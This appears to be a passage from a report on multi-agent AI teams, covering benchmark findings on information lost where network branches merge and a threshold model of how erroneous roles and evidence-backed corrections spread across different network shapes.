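Sparse teams can also lose information even when no agent rejects it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) placed traceable pieces of information in messages and checked whether they survived. Chains, trees and networks with merging branches lost more of them than networks with direct routes. Where branches merged, a piece often arrived from one branch but was missing from the combined reply. In a software team, a warning that nobody is building a required function could disappear this way.

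A team can limit the spread of errors and still accept corrections if agents copy a well-supported change at a lower threshold. Suppose they copy a bare job label only when 30% of their neighbors hold it, but 25% is enough when a neighbor also posts a list of unbuilt functions. In the grouped network, a wrong role then stops at four agents, while a supported correction can reach all 12. In the ring, both spread to everyone. In the complete network, neither spreads. For a correction to spread there, a single agent's evidence would have to persuade teammates who see ten others still in the wrong job.
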